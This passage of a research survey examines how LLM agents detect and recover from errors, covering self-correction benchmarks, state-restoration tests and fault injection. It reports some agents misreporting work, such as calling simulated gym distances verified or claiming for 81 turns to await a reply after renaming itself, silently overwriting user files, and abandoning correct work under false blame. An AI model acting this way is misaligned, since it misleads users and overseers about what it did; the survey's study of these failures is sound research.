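The streaks of wrong steps are also short. After a wrong step, software agents got the next step right about 60% of the time, which is consistent with the quick recoveries that Duan and colleagues found. But a correct step doesn't mean the agent has fixed its earlier error. In roughly 84% of failed software and terminal runs, the final step was correct according to Rahman and colleagues' labels.

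### Hard tasks as another explanation

Errors can cluster even if none of them influences another. Agents make more mistakes on hard tasks, so a wrong step is often a sign of a hard task, on which the next step is also more likely to be wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) raises this objection against most of the evidence for rising error rates, and identifies Sinha and colleagues' work as the closest to an intervention.

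Difficulty alone can produce a very large ratio. Imagine a set of equally long runs in which 92% are easy, with a 1% chance of error at each step, and 8% are hard, with a 50% chance. Within each run, every step is independent of the others. About 4.9% of all steps are wrong. Most of the wrong steps come from hard runs, so the error rate after a wrong step is

(0.08 × 0.50² + 0.92 × 0.01²) / 0.049 ≈ 41%

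while the rate after a right step is about 3.1%. The ratio is about 13, nearly the same as in Rahman and colleagues' software runs, without any contamination.

Real runs don't divide so neatly, but the differences between them do seem to affect the ratios. Judging by the published step counts, Rahman and colleagues calculated their ratios from all the runs, more than half of which contain no mistakes. By a rough calculation from those counts and the typical length of a failed run, leaving out the error-free runs would lower the ratios to about 6 for software and 5 for the terminal. These lower ratios could still reflect difficulty, since some failed runs are harder than others and a single run can have easy and hard stretches.

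The same problem affects a figure from SWE-agent, a harness for software repair. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that 90.5% of SWE-agent's edits with GPT-4 eventually succeeded, but only 57.2% did after a failed attempt. Edits that fail at first are probably harder on average, so this gap would exist even if the failed attempt had no effect on the model.

To rule out task difficulty as the cause of later errors, researchers have to control where the earlier errors occur. Sinha and colleagues varied the errors in the history while keeping the task and its length the same. Cheng and colleagues compared attempts at identical problems. Including a wrong solution made the context longer, but including correct solutions generally improved accuracy, so the extra length is unlikely to explain why accuracy fell after wrong ones. Amit and colleagues also chose where to place the errors,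 and measured the effect of length separately.

*Pigeonholing* (2026) examines whether models stay reliable on the problems they normally solve when the context contains earlier errors. For Gemma2 9B, the correlation between accuracy with and without earlier errors was 0.30 after two errors and about zero after ten, at which point its usual success on a problem no longer predicted its performance. The effect varies a lot between models, as Gemini 2.5 Pro kept a correlation of 0.73 after two errors. A low correlation can also arise when a model solves nearly all the problems or nearly none.

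These experiments show that errors in the context can cause more errors, but they involve little or no interaction with an environment. In a real run, an error can also cause later failures by changing the environment. An agent that breaks its Python installation will probably see later commands fail even if nothing in its context mentions the mistake. Pakhomov and colleagues separate these two causes by restoring an agent to an exact point in its task and changing either the record in its context or the environment. They find that the effect of a cleaner record depends on the state of the environment.

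Rahman and colleagues' ratios combine the effects of difficulty, the environment and the context, so they probably greatly overstate contamination. They also come from models released in 2025, including Kimi K2, which self-conditioned in Sinha and colleagues' experiment. The small losses for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro suggest that contamination may be weaker in strong reasoning models, but Cheng and colleagues tested them only on mathematics problems, where a wrong solution affects only the context.

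## The view that agents can recover but seldom try

People who hold the third view think an agent that carries on after a mistake could often have corrected it. They think models already have the skills that recovery needs, such as rechecking a sum or closing the wrong window, but rarely use them during ordinary work on a task.

Developers need a better model if an agent can't recover from errors, but a different prompt or harness might be enough if it can and doesn't try. To tell these cases apart, researchers give a model the same error twice and change something other than the error's difficulty, such as who appears to have made it or whether the instructions mention recovery.

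### The user's error and the model's own

Ken Tsui, an independent researcher, built *Self-Correction Bench* to make this comparison for text answers. One simple example gives 3 as the answer to 1 + 1. When the error was in the user's message, the model explained that the answer is 2. When Tsui put the error at the start of the model's own reply, as if the model had just written it, the model ended the reply without correcting it.

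Tsui tested 14 open models that do not write out long reasoning before they answer. The benchmark has 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school mathematics problems with planted errors, and 448 mathematics problems with errors that language models really made. The "blind spot" compares how often a model reaches the right answer in the two conditions:

B = 1 − P(correct | error is the model's) / P(correct | error is the user's)

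If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the error is the user's and 28% of the time when the error is its own, its blind spot is 65%. The average across the 14 models was 64.5%. This figure is the relative drop in accuracy, so it does not mean that the models left 64.5% of their errors uncorrected.

Adding the single word "Wait" after the model's error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. For several models it also closed most of the gap to a reasoning version of the same model:

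| Model and its reasoning version | Correct after its own error | With "Wait" added | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 56.7% | 90.2% | 90.8% |
| Phi-4 and Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 32.5% | 70.1% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off and on | 4.5% | 79.3% | 89.4% |

"Wait" contains no information about the problem, so the models must already have been able to solve most of these items. This is strong evidence of an unused ability, but it is less clear why the models didn't use it. The two conditions differ both in who made the error and in whether the model is starting a reply or has just finished one, and Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate these. The model may leave its own error uncorrected because it has apparently just given its final answer, after which it would normally stop.

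The effect is also much smaller on errors the models made themselves. When Tsui took errors that models had left uncorrected in their own answers and presented them as someone else's, the models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. This is a lower bound on the ability the models have but don't use, because they might catch more with a better prompt. But most natural errors may persist because the model can't recognize them.

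Every item in the benchmark contains an error, so the experiment can't show how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a correct answer. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) collects cases in which agents damage correct work because they are falsely told it contains an error. Some agents accept the blame but stop before changing anything. Others find evidence that the work is sound and change it anyway. A standing instruction to look for mistakes could therefore make an agent fail some tasks it would otherwise have completed.

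### Later models and silent corrections

The blind spot is smaller in later models, but some still have it. Tsui measured a blind spot of 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Reasoning models had a small blind spot or a negative one, where negative means they corrected their own errors more often than the user's.

In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tested models in a situation closer to an agent's. They planted a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in the model's earlier reasoning and asked it to audit its work. In the other conditions, they also repeated the claim word for word in a user message, a tool output or an entry in the system's memory. They used only tasks on which the model had failed to correct the claim without the audit request, so their rates don't show how common such failures are.

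Llama-3.3-70B never identified the claim as wrong in 30 mathematics tasks when it appeared only in the model's own reasoning, but did so in 86.7% of them when the claim was repeated as a memory entry. The same change raised Claude Sonnet 4's rate from 53.3% to 93.3%. At least one outside label produced a significant improvement in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task. Repeating the claim inside the model's own reasoning barely helped, so pointing to the error does not fully explain the improvement. Reasoning models again had less to gain. In a small check, DeepSeek-R1 identified the error every time under every label.

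Chen and colleagues argue that the label matters more than the word "Wait". A user message containing only the claim did at least as well as one beginning with "Wait" in nearly every combination they tested. They put the word in the user's message, whereas Tsui put it in the model's own reply. Tsui also compared the internal activity of two small models and found that "Wait" produced almost none of the shift associated with changing the speaker. The two prompts probably work in different ways, and neither result rules out the other.

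Chen and colleagues counted a correction only if the model named the wrong claim and rejected it. Models often worked out the right answer without mentioning the claim, and changing the label made no significant difference to the accuracy of their final answers. But each combination had only 30 tasks, so a difference of as much as 17 points could fail to reach significance. Failing to flag an error can still do harm. In a separate test on tasks that Qwen2.5-72B normally solved, the model adopted a wrong claim from its own reasoning about 83% of the time, compared with at most 3.3% when the claim came from outside.

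*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) makes the same distinction between correcting an error and bypassing it. In one example, a planted step claims that "not true" equals "true", and the model then uses the right value without comment. Human annotators classed this as a bypass, but an automatic judge counted it as self-correction and so overstated how often models correct themselves. A bypass may be enough for a text answer, but an agent that has already saved the wrong value in a file has to go back and change it, even if its later calculations are correct.

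### How RETRACE tests restoration

Bang and colleagues' test, RETRACE, measures whether agents that operate a computer can return to an earlier state through their own mouse and keyboard actions. It uses tasks from OSWorld and WindowsAgentArena, two collections of desktop tasks on Linux and Windows, and has three stages.

First, each agent performs the tasks, and the researchers keep its successful runs. They replay the recorded actions of each run three times and discard the run unless every replay succeeds. This leaves about 64% of the candidate starting points. Without this filter, a later failure could come from a slow-loading window or an unexpected pop-up.

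Next, they pick a step in the middle of the run as the target. A second copy of the same model, instructed to go off course, then takes the computer somewhere unrelated, usually with one action in the short version of the test and five in the long one.

The agent under test then has a fixed number of steps. When it has finished, the harness replays the rest of the original run from wherever the agent has left the computer. Suppose the target was followed by actions aₖ, …, a_T. The recovered state ŝ passes if

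Φ(replay of aₖ, …, a_T from ŝ) = 1 and similarity(ŝ, target) ≥ 0.99

Here Φ is the benchmark's own check of the completed task, which can reveal hidden changes, and the second condition compares the two screenshots. The combined test is strict but not clearly better than a simpler judge. In a sample of 50 cases where RETRACE and a GPT-5.4 judge disagreed, human annotators sided with RETRACE only 54% of the time.

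Bang and colleagues compared two ways of running the agent. In implicit recovery, it carries on with the user's task, with instructions that don't mention an error. In explicit recovery, the same model gets a screenshot of the target state and instructions to return to it. Explicit recovery did better by an average of 17.86 percentage points across the two sets of tasks. In implicit recovery, EvoCUA-32B, an open model trained specifically for computer use, restored the target state less than 1% of the time on average.

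The researchers conclude that the ability is latent. However, the explicit prompt does more than encourage the agent to try. It also tells the agent that something has gone wrong and exactly where to return, so the agent doesn't have to notice the error or do most of the diagnosis. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Tyen and colleagues that models could repair an error once they knew its location but could not find it themselves. An agent with that weakness would do badly in implicit recovery and well in explicit recovery however hard it tried. The 17.86 points are best read as evidence that agents can often complete a recovery once they are told that there is an error and where to return.

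### Restoring a state and finding another route

The implicit agent is also at a disadvantage because nobody has asked it to restore anything. Its job is to finish the task. The rates at which agents restored the target without a prompt on OSWorld change in an odd way as the step limit rises:

| Model | Up to 2 steps | Up to 4 steps | Up to 5 steps | Up to 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27.0% | 13.3% | 8.8% | 6.4% |
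| GPT-5.4 | 17.9% | 6.3% | 5.8% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 7.3% | 6.1% | 5.3% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 7.3% | 7.8% | 12.3% | 7.8% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 0.9% | 2.0% | 0.9% | 1.4% |

Bang and colleagues take these figures as further evidence that agents struggle to restore earlier states. But extra steps can't make an agent less able to restore a state. The figures in the first three rows more likely fall because the agents went past the target. An agent that closes the wrong window at step one and resumes the task at step two will be well beyond the target by step ten. Its screen no longer matches the target, and replaying the remaining actions repeats work it has already done. RETRACE counts this as a failure although the agent did what the user wanted. The explicit agent avoids the problem because it has instructions to stop when it reaches the target.

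The researchers also found that agents' written reasoning in implicit recovery had little in common with the recovery prompt, and they infer that the agents rarely attempted recovery. This inference has the same weakness, because an agent that closes an unwanted window and continues its task has no reason to write about returning to a goal state. A fairer comparison would let the unprompted agent continue and check whether it completed the task.

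This explains much of the apparent conflict with Duan and colleagues' recovery rate of 54.8% on desktop tasks, which includes recoveries by any route. If an agent opens the wrong spreadsheet, leaves it open and then finds the right one, Duan and colleagues would count a recovery, but RETRACE would not, because the screen now has an extra window.

Taking another route is often better than retracing steps because it is quicker, but it can leave damage behind. Bang and colleagues give the example of an agent that organises a folder as requested but silently overwrites files the user wanted to keep.

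Recovery rates can be low even when any route to completing the task counts, though. In *CUA-Recovery*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) had six agents resume their own failed runs from the wrong step or up to 25 steps after it, with no warning that anything was wrong. Each agent had three attempts, and an attempt counted if it completed the task. The highest recovery rate at any starting point was 25.5%, from GPT 5.5. Claude Opus 4.8 reached at most 7.7%, although it completed 68.9% of the simpler source tasks from a clean start.

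These rates are low partly because of how Hu and colleagues chose the cases. They used only failed runs and looked in each for the earliest mistake that the agent did not undo. The test therefore excludes the errors that agents fix within a couple of steps, which make up much of Duan and colleagues' total, and measures recovery from the errors that agents find hardest to fix.

It also bears on the claim that agents would recover if they tried. Agents explicitly recognised the inherited problem in at most 44.0% of cases. Averaged across the six agents, they completed the task in 15.6% of runs when they recognised the problem and 12.2% when they didn't. Many identified the problem but then left the affected files or records as they were, or repaired only some of the consequences. Leaving them unchanged fits the view that agents fail to act on what they know. Partial repair looks more like a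 limit on ability, because the agent did try.

### Does better restoration finish more tasks?

Being able to restore an earlier state on request is only useful if the agent then completes the task. Bang and colleagues first tested the ideal case, in which the harness rebuilds the earlier state exactly. They took 83 OSWorld runs that EvoCUA-32B had failed and let the agent try again from a restored state up to five times. Resuming partway through worked better than starting over, even when the researchers chose the earlier step at random. The advantage was larger when the agent had only one or two attempts.

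That comparison shows that an agent benefits from keeping its correct early work. It doesn't show that going back is better than carrying on, because none of the four starting points was the wrong state itself.

They then tested agents that had to do the restoring themselves. After every step, a separate model, Qwen3.6-Plus, checked for an error. If it found one, it chose the step to return to, and a copy of the agent had ten steps to get there. The original agent then resumed. These are the shares of OSWorld tasks completed, averaged over two runs, with the spread between runs:

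| Model | Without recovery | With recovery | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.27% ± 0.70 | 71.81% ± 1.51 | +1.54 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38.76% ± 0.64 | 41.56% ± 4.14 | +2.80 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 17.25% ± 1.55 | 15.74% ± 0.65 | −1.51 |
| EvoCUA-32B | 54.88% ± 4.39 | 51.55% ± 2.54 | −3.33 |

None of these differences, neither the two gains nor the two losses, is clearly larger than the variation between runs. The most convincing result comes from a separate set of three runs with Qwen3.5-9B. When the recovery agent saw the run's history only up to the target, and not the mistake that followed, the success rate rose from 39.38% to 44.26%. Other versions of the recovery prompt added between 0.8 and 1.7 points.

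An outside model noticed the errors and chose the target, so these figures are weak evidence of what agents would achieve alone. They also include the effects of false alarms and failed restorations, which can leave an agent worse off than before. Bang and colleagues describe two ways a failed restoration misleads the agent that resumes the task.

In the first, the agent focuses on something in the restored screen that was not part of the target. One agent had to right-align some text on a slide. After the restoration, the cursor was hovering over the alignment button, so the agent clicked it without first selecting the text.

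In the second, the agent acts as though the restoration had worked. Another agent was changing a document's font and should have returned to an open list of fonts. A terminal window covered the screen instead, but the agent scrolled down to look for Times New Roman. The harness may have contributed to this mistake. After each recovery attempt, it removes the later history and adds a note that the environment has been recovered, even when the attempt has failed.

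### Does forward-only training weaken recovery?

Bang and colleagues suggest that training on runs that go straight to the goal may weaken a model's ability to go back. They base this on a comparison of five models, in which the three general-purpose ones (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-9B) gained more from the explicit prompt than the two trained specifically for computer use (EvoCUA-32B and UI-TARS-1.5-7B).

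Five models are too few to isolate the effect of training, and the two specialists behaved differently. In follow-up tests of the short version on OSWorld, UI-TARS restored the target in 27% to 32% of cases with an explicit prompt, while EvoCUA did so in 0% to 4%. EvoCUA did better on the Windows tasks, at 14% to 20%, which makes a general loss of the ability unlikely. The test states also came from each model's own successful runs, so some models may have had easier states to restore. On OSWorld, for example, a quarter of UI-TARS's cases came from the Chrome browser and none of EvoCUA's did.

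A proper test would start with one model and change only its training. Hu and colleagues did this with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. They trained one copy on successful runs and another on a similar amount of text showing recoveries from real errors, both from the same set of tasks. On the original model's failed runs, the share of cases in which the agent recognised the error changed as follows:

| Training | Recognised the error | Completed source tasks from a clean start |
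|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 19.9% | 9.2% |
| Successful runs | 23.6% | 13.8% |
| Recovery runs | 35.2% | 24.5% |

Training on forward-only examples of successful runs improved recognition slightly, but much less than training on examples of recovery. However, the training was fairly short, and Hu and colleagues measured recognition rather than the ability to restore a state, so much longer forward-only training could still have the effect that Bang and colleagues suspect.

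Tsui found similar evidence for text. In most of the ordinary training collections he examined, the typical example contained no correction words such as "wait" or "hold on", while in two large collections written by reasoning models it contained between 30 and 170. Training Llama-3.1-8B on only 5,306 examples from one of these two reduced its blind spot by 76.0%. The model improved on mathematics problems even though almost none of the examples were about mathematics, so it had probably learned a general habit of correcting itself.

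## Whether agents act on error messages, test results and other feedback

An agent that runs its code and reads the output gets information from outside the model, which it can't get by rereading its own answer. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, measured how much outside information matters. Models answered reasoning questions, then reviewed their answers and answered again up to twice. In one condition, the models weren't told whether they were right. In the other, the researchers used the answer key to stop the review as soon as an answer was correct.

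| Model and questions | First answer | After two reviews without feedback | With the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

Without feedback, the models replaced too many right answers with wrong ones. The answer key prevented this, and a model doesn't need much skill to benefit from it. GPT-3.5 missed 24.2% of the common-sense questions, which have five options each. Two more random guesses among the options it had not yet tried would have fixed half of these mistakes and raised its accuracy to 87.9%. Its measured accuracy was 89.7%, so most of the gain could have come from learning that an answer was wrong.

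These models are now about three years old, and the paper's title no longer describes the best current models. In Tsui's tests, reasoning models had little or no blind spot for their own errors. Even in 2023, the loss in accuracy depended on the wording of the request. GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy on school mathematics fell only from 91.5% to 91.0% when the prompt asked it to verify its answer and explain. But an agent needs feedback from its environment to find out that a file is missing or that a test fails, because it can't learn this by rereading its own work.

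### What coding feedback reveals about the cause

Most of the feedback a coding agent gets is of four kinds:

| Feedback | What it reveals | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax check | Python cannot parse the code, and roughly where | Whether code that parses does the right thing |
| Traceback | The type of error and the chain of calls that led to it | Where the wrong value first arose, which may be in another file |
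| Failing test | A case where the code's behaviour differs from what the test expects | Which line is responsible, and whether the test itself is right |
| Exit code | Whether the command reported a failure | Nearly everything else |

Exit codes are the hardest to interpret, because a test command that finds a bug returns a non-zero code even though it worked as intended. Woo and colleagues point out that an exception printed by a test does not mean the tool call failed. They also cite an audit by Mehan (2026) of servers that supply tools to agents, in which structured error fields flagged 18 of 21 deliberately caused failures but never included a cause or a fix.

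*Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) analysed 9,374 runs by 19 agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs in Python projects. One bug, in the plotting library Matplotlib, has an obvious symptom but no obvious cause, and none of the agents got the three-line fix right. On certain high-resolution screens, a figure's resolution doubles every time a program saves and reloads it, from 200 to 400 to 800. This happens because the method that saves the figure stores a value that the library has already doubled.

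Mehtiyev and Assunção found 12 bugs that no agent fixed, even though the fixes were short. The best agents found the right file in all 12 cases and edited it in 10, but they didn't understand the bugs. Another failing test probably wouldn't have helped them understand.

### Tests that pass on wrong code

Suppose an agent writes a leap-year function that returns true for every year divisible by four, and the test tries only 2023 and 2024. The test passes, although the function is wrong about 1900. The agent now has evidence that its code works, which may make it less likely to check it again.

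Better error messages can't help when the test reports no error. Ray and Goyal (2026), in *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, saw this in a small check on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. They gave the harness one test per problem and kept the full set of tests hidden. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B passed the visible test on all 15 problems at the first attempt, so the harness never requested a repair, but one of the answers failed the hidden tests. Fifteen problems are too few to show how often weak tests hide errors.

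Coding agents often write the test themselves, so a misunderstanding of the bug can end up in both the fix and the test. *RepoLaunch* (2026) classifies failed runs from several coding agents on bugs in many programming languages. In some runs, the agent's test ran but didn't reproduce the bug. More often, at least on Linux, the agent couldn't work out how to run the project, so it had no way to check its fix. Both problems were more common on Windows.

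Testing seems to help. Mehtiyev and Assunção compared agents on the same tasks and found that those that read more of the code before editing and spent more of their steps on validation succeeded more often. This comparison controls for task difficulty but not for the model, and a stronger model may both test more and write better fixes.

### Recovery after repeated failures

*SWE-agent* (2024) contains the best-known figures on how coding agents respond to a refused edit. Its harness checks every edit for serious errors, such as bad indentation. If it finds one, it leaves the file unchanged and returns the error to the model. GPT-4 Turbo had at least one refused edit in 51.7% of its runs on 2,294 tasks. In these runs, as mentioned earlier, the chance that an edit would eventually succeed fell from 90.5% to 57.2% after one refusal.

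Of the unbroken series of refused edits, 810 ended with a successful edit and 555 did not. The successful series contained 2.2 refusals on average and the unsuccessful ones 5.59. However, a series counted as unsuccessful if the agent's next action was anything other than an edit, even if the agent stopped to reread the file, which is probably sensible after several refusals.

On a smaller set of 300 tasks, the agent solved 18.0% with the check and 15.0% without it. This difference of nine tasks could be partly due to chance. The check both reports the error and keeps the broken edit out of the file, so the experiment can't show which of these helped.

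These figures are also out of date. GPT-4o attributed 23.4% of the agent's failures on the smaller set to edits that the agent did not recover from. In *RepoLaunch*, loops of edits and errors account for less than 4% of failures in newer models. The tasks were different, and language models assigned the categories in both cases, but the drop is large enough that newer models are very likely better at recovering from bad edits.

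Some of the improvement comes from making fewer errors in the first place. Mehtiyev and Assunção describe two runs on the same one-line fix in the same harness. GPT-4 took 36 actions, made 28 syntax errors and never ran the project's tests. Claude 4 Sonnet took 37 actions, made no syntax errors and solved the task with a single edit, which it checked several times before submitting. Because that edit was accepted, the run doesn't show how Claude would have handled a refused one.

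Studies of repeated debugging find a similar decline. In *The Debugging Decay Index* (2025), which tested 18 models on HumanEval, debugging typically became less effective at a roughly exponential rate with repeated attempts. In *Large Language Model Guided Self-Debugging Code Generation* (2025), GPT-4 had almost nothing left to gain by the third attempt, while a much smaller Qwen model made useful gains until the fifth.

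This decline can happen even if a model keeps using feedback. For example, a model might have 100 faulty programs to fix, with a 60% chance of fixing each of 50 programs at every attempt and no chance of fixing the other 50. On average, it would fix 30 programs at the first attempt, 12 at the second, about 5 at the third and about 2 at the fourth. The gains decay exponentially although the model's chance of fixing each remaining fixable program stays at 60%. The self-debugging study gives this kind of explanation for GPT-4, which solves the fixable problems early and leaves few for later.

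Difficulty is probably only part of the explanation, though. *The Debugging Decay Index* reports that starting afresh at the right moment improved final accuracy without extra computation. Since a fresh attempt faces the same problem, continuing from the failed program seems to make the next repair less likely to work.

Task difficulty also distorts studies of whole runs. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) cites earlier work in which Python errors during a run were associated with lower success. Many studies have found that longer runs fail more often. But when Mehtiyev and Assunção compared runs on the same task, the successful ones tended to be longer. A count of errors or steps is therefore a poor measure of how well an agent uses feedback unless the tasks are the same.

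### Evidence that agents had but did not use

A mistaken belief often produces no error message, but something the agent reads later may contradict it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examines 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. In 68 of the runs (72%), something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed. Agents acted on the evidence in only 7 runs. In 41 runs the evidence reached an agent that never mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

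An agent or tool flagged that something was wrong in 29 runs (31%). The agents usually responded by retrying or making a new plan. No response fully removed the wrong belief or other wrong state, and only four removed part of it. Typically the new plan changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem, so the same loop came back in a different form.

The paper also describes a run from another collection, in which an agent has to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. The agent renames its own chat account "Alex Turner", sends the question to someone else and reports for the next 81 turns that it is waiting for a reply. Two of the observations it receives contain evidence of the mistake.

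These figures are tentative because Claude annotated all the runs, and the researchers have not yet measured its agreement with human annotators. On the runs that already had human labels, Claude placed the start of the error within one step of the human-labelled decisive error 59% of the time. Claude also had the information that the runs had failed, which makes a contradiction much easier to spot.

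A larger problem is that the sample contains only failures. Suppose 1,000 runs contain an error, and 800 of them also contain evidence of it. Agents act on the evidence in 600 of those runs and succeed, and they ignore it in the other 200 and fail. Of the 200 runs without evidence, 80 fail. A researcher who reads only the 280 failures finds evidence in 71% of them and no agent that acted on it, although agents acted on it in 75% of the runs that contained it.

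Because the study sampled only failed runs, it is not very surprising that no response removed the wrong state. A run where one did would probably have succeeded and been excluded. The study gives good reason to think that agents often leave evidence unused in failed runs, but it can't show how often they ignore it in general.

Some of the failures were also not entirely the agents' fault. One of the source collections contains 58 runs from a system called Magentic-One. In 26 of them, a content filter stopped the agent in charge, and in 25 of those 26, the harness then returned a final answer that no agent had written.

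### How much detail an error message needs

Ray and Goyal tested how the content of an error message affects repair in 50 small text games. The model submitted a plan of up to four commands, and the harness ran it from the start of the game. If the plan failed, the model received one of four kinds of feedback and tried again, with four attempts in total.

| Feedback after a failed plan | Games won, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Games won, Llama-3.1-8B |
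|---|---|---|
| Original error message | 14 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| Position of the error and the rejected command | 18 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| Position, rejected command and allowed commands, in prose | 35 of 50 | 29 of 50 |
| The same information in labelled fields | 36 of 50 | 29 of 50 |

Nearly all of the gain came from the list of allowed commands. In one game, the model planned to go east, open a chest and take a spork, but the chest was already open, so the game rejected the second command. The original message gave only the command's number and said that it was not admissible. The full feedback listed 12 allowed commands, one of which took the spork from the chest. The model put that command in its next plan and won.

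More attempts didn't make up for the missing information. In a subset of 15 games, Qwen won 4 with the original message, whether it had four attempts or eight. However, the games need only two correct steps, so the list of 12 allowed commands may contain most of the solution. Few real tools could offer a comparable list.

Prokopiou, Aidinis and colleagues found almost no benefit from more informative error messages in *What Drives Recovery in Agentic Text-to-Cypher?* (2026). Their agents turned questions into queries in Cypher, a language for graph databases. When a query failed, the agent received either the database's error message or a hint that a language model had written after checking the query against the database's structure. Across 1,917 failed queries from six models, the revised query's result matched the reference result in 19.9% of cases with the database's message and 20.9%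 with the hint.

The two results are consistent if detail helps only when it adds information the model lacks. In the text games, the model had to guess which commands the game would accept. In the Cypher experiment, the prompt already included the database's structure, and the raw error message could be quite specific. One query failed because it used YEAR(), which exists in SQL but not in Cypher. A model that can write Cypher can probably fix this once the error shows that the database rejected the function.

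Prokopiou and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit comes from detecting the failure and trying again. They did not test a retry without any message, so it is unknown how much the raw error text contributes. Their closest comparison between raw error text and richer hints covers only 214 queries from two models, so richer hints could still have a modest advantage.

One paper reports that its system recovers 91.7% of failed queries, but it counts a query as recovered as soon as it returns any result, right or wrong. The correct result was empty for 230 of the 1,917 queries. An agent that treats an empty result as an error and keeps loosening the query until it finds something will get these wrong, but will receive full marks for doing so on one of the benchmark's scores.

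### Missing signals and unused ones

There is evidence that agents fail to act on the feedback they get. *Failure as a Process* concludes that recovery depends less on whether an error is visible than on whether the agent acts on it. Woo and colleagues gave open models a temporary error, to which the right response was to repeat the call. Five of the six models, which had 7 to 35 billion parameters, did so in at most 37% of cases. These models are small by current standards, and their response also depended on where the error message appeared in the context.

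In other experiments, agents did better when they were given a signal that had been missing. In one, cited by Woo and colleagues, Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) studied tools that fail silently. When a monitor added a note to the tool's result naming the problem and the tools that could fix it, success on ToolMaze rose from 10.9% to 28.1% across four models. The note gave advice as well as a warning, so a warning alone might have helped less.

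An agent can also act on outdated information. *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* tests a harness that decides when to refresh the agent's view of its environment. The harness raised the success rate by 3 percentage points over 300 runs, and by more when the agent's information was badly outdated. But refreshing harmed some runs, and the new information accounted for only part of the benefit.

An agent may understand clear feedback about a fault in its editor or tools and still have no way to fix it. Of the coding sessions that stayed off course after a correction, *Wink* attributes 19% to such faults.

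The main obstacle to recovery therefore depends on the kind of error. Older models had serious trouble acting on explicit errors, and some small models still do, but the decline in edit loops suggests that recent strong models handle these errors much better. With silent errors, there is often no feedback to act on. Rahman and colleagues found that agents caught only about one in seven first mistakes when nothing was visibly broken, and a weak test can make this worse by reporting success.

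Agents probably have the most trouble when evidence of an error, such as a remark that some distances are simulated or a reply that never comes, is in the context but not marked as an error. The agent has the information it needs, and the difficulty is connecting it to a decision it made many steps earlier.

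## What happens when faults are planted on purpose

Fault injection helps show whether an agent would have finished a task without its mistake, which a recording of an ordinary run can't show. Researchers run the same tasks with and without a fault planted at a known point, and compare the results. Since the tasks are identical, their difficulty can't explain the difference.

Engineers have long tested computer hardware and live web services by planting faults in them. In an agent, they can plant a fault in a tool's reply, in the model's own output, or in the state and history the agent starts from. Tool replies are the easiest to alter because the harness already passes each one to the model.

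### Disabling a tool

*Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager and colleagues, 2025) disables a function just as the agent tries to use it. The benchmark has 830 questions about databases and 4,450 functions for querying them. The agent finds functions with a search tool and writes code to call them. Every question has at least two solutions that share no functions, usually one function that answers it directly and a chain of simpler ones, so the task is still solvable after a function from one solution is disabled. When the agent calls the disabled function, it gets a message saying that the function is unavailable and to try another.

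| Model | Correct without the fault | Correct with the fault | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 71.4% | 41.1% | 30.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 64.1% | 35.3% | 28.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 38.9% | 25.1 |
| GPT-4o | 60.5% | 38.4% | 22.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 42.3% | 23.3% | 19.0 |

Every model lost more than a third of its correct answers. Even an agent that reacts perfectly to the error message would still lose some, because the fault forces it to find another solution when one would otherwise have been enough, and it may never find a second.

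Finding the alternative seems to be much of the problem. When Wang and colleagues listed only the functions needed for a question in the prompt, Qwen 2.5 lost very little accuracy to the fault. When they added around 80 irrelevant functions, its accuracy under the fault fell below 40%. In the version with the search tool, a correct function never appeared in the search results in 53% to 66% of each model's failures. These failures presumably include agents that stopped searching, so the figures don't separate poor searching from giving up.

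The models also differed in whether they gave up when they should. When only useless functions were available, Llama 3.3 often stopped before using all its turns, while Qwen 2.5 generally kept trying. These models are all old now, and none is a reasoning model.

### Explicit and silent faults in ToolMaze

The fault in *Hell or High Water* is always explicit and permanent. ToolMaze, introduced in *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026), varies both properties. It has 400 tasks built from 270 simulated tools, and each task is run without a fault and with four kinds of fault. Explicit faults are errors such as HTTP 503, while silent faults are normal-looking replies with bad content, such as a negative stock count. Each can be temporary, affecting only the first call to the tool, or permanent. Where several tools are interchangeable, the fault attaches to whichever one the agent calls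 first, so the agent can't avoid it by luck.

The table covers four of the nine models and shows the share of tasks each completed. In each pair, the first figure is for a standard prompt and the second is for one that warned the agent that tools might fail or return unexpected data.

| Model | No fault | Explicit, temporary | Explicit, permanent | Silent, temporary | Silent, permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
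| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0% | 49.0% → 75.5% | 27.0% → 39.5% | 5.8% → 27.8% | 6.0% → 25.3% |
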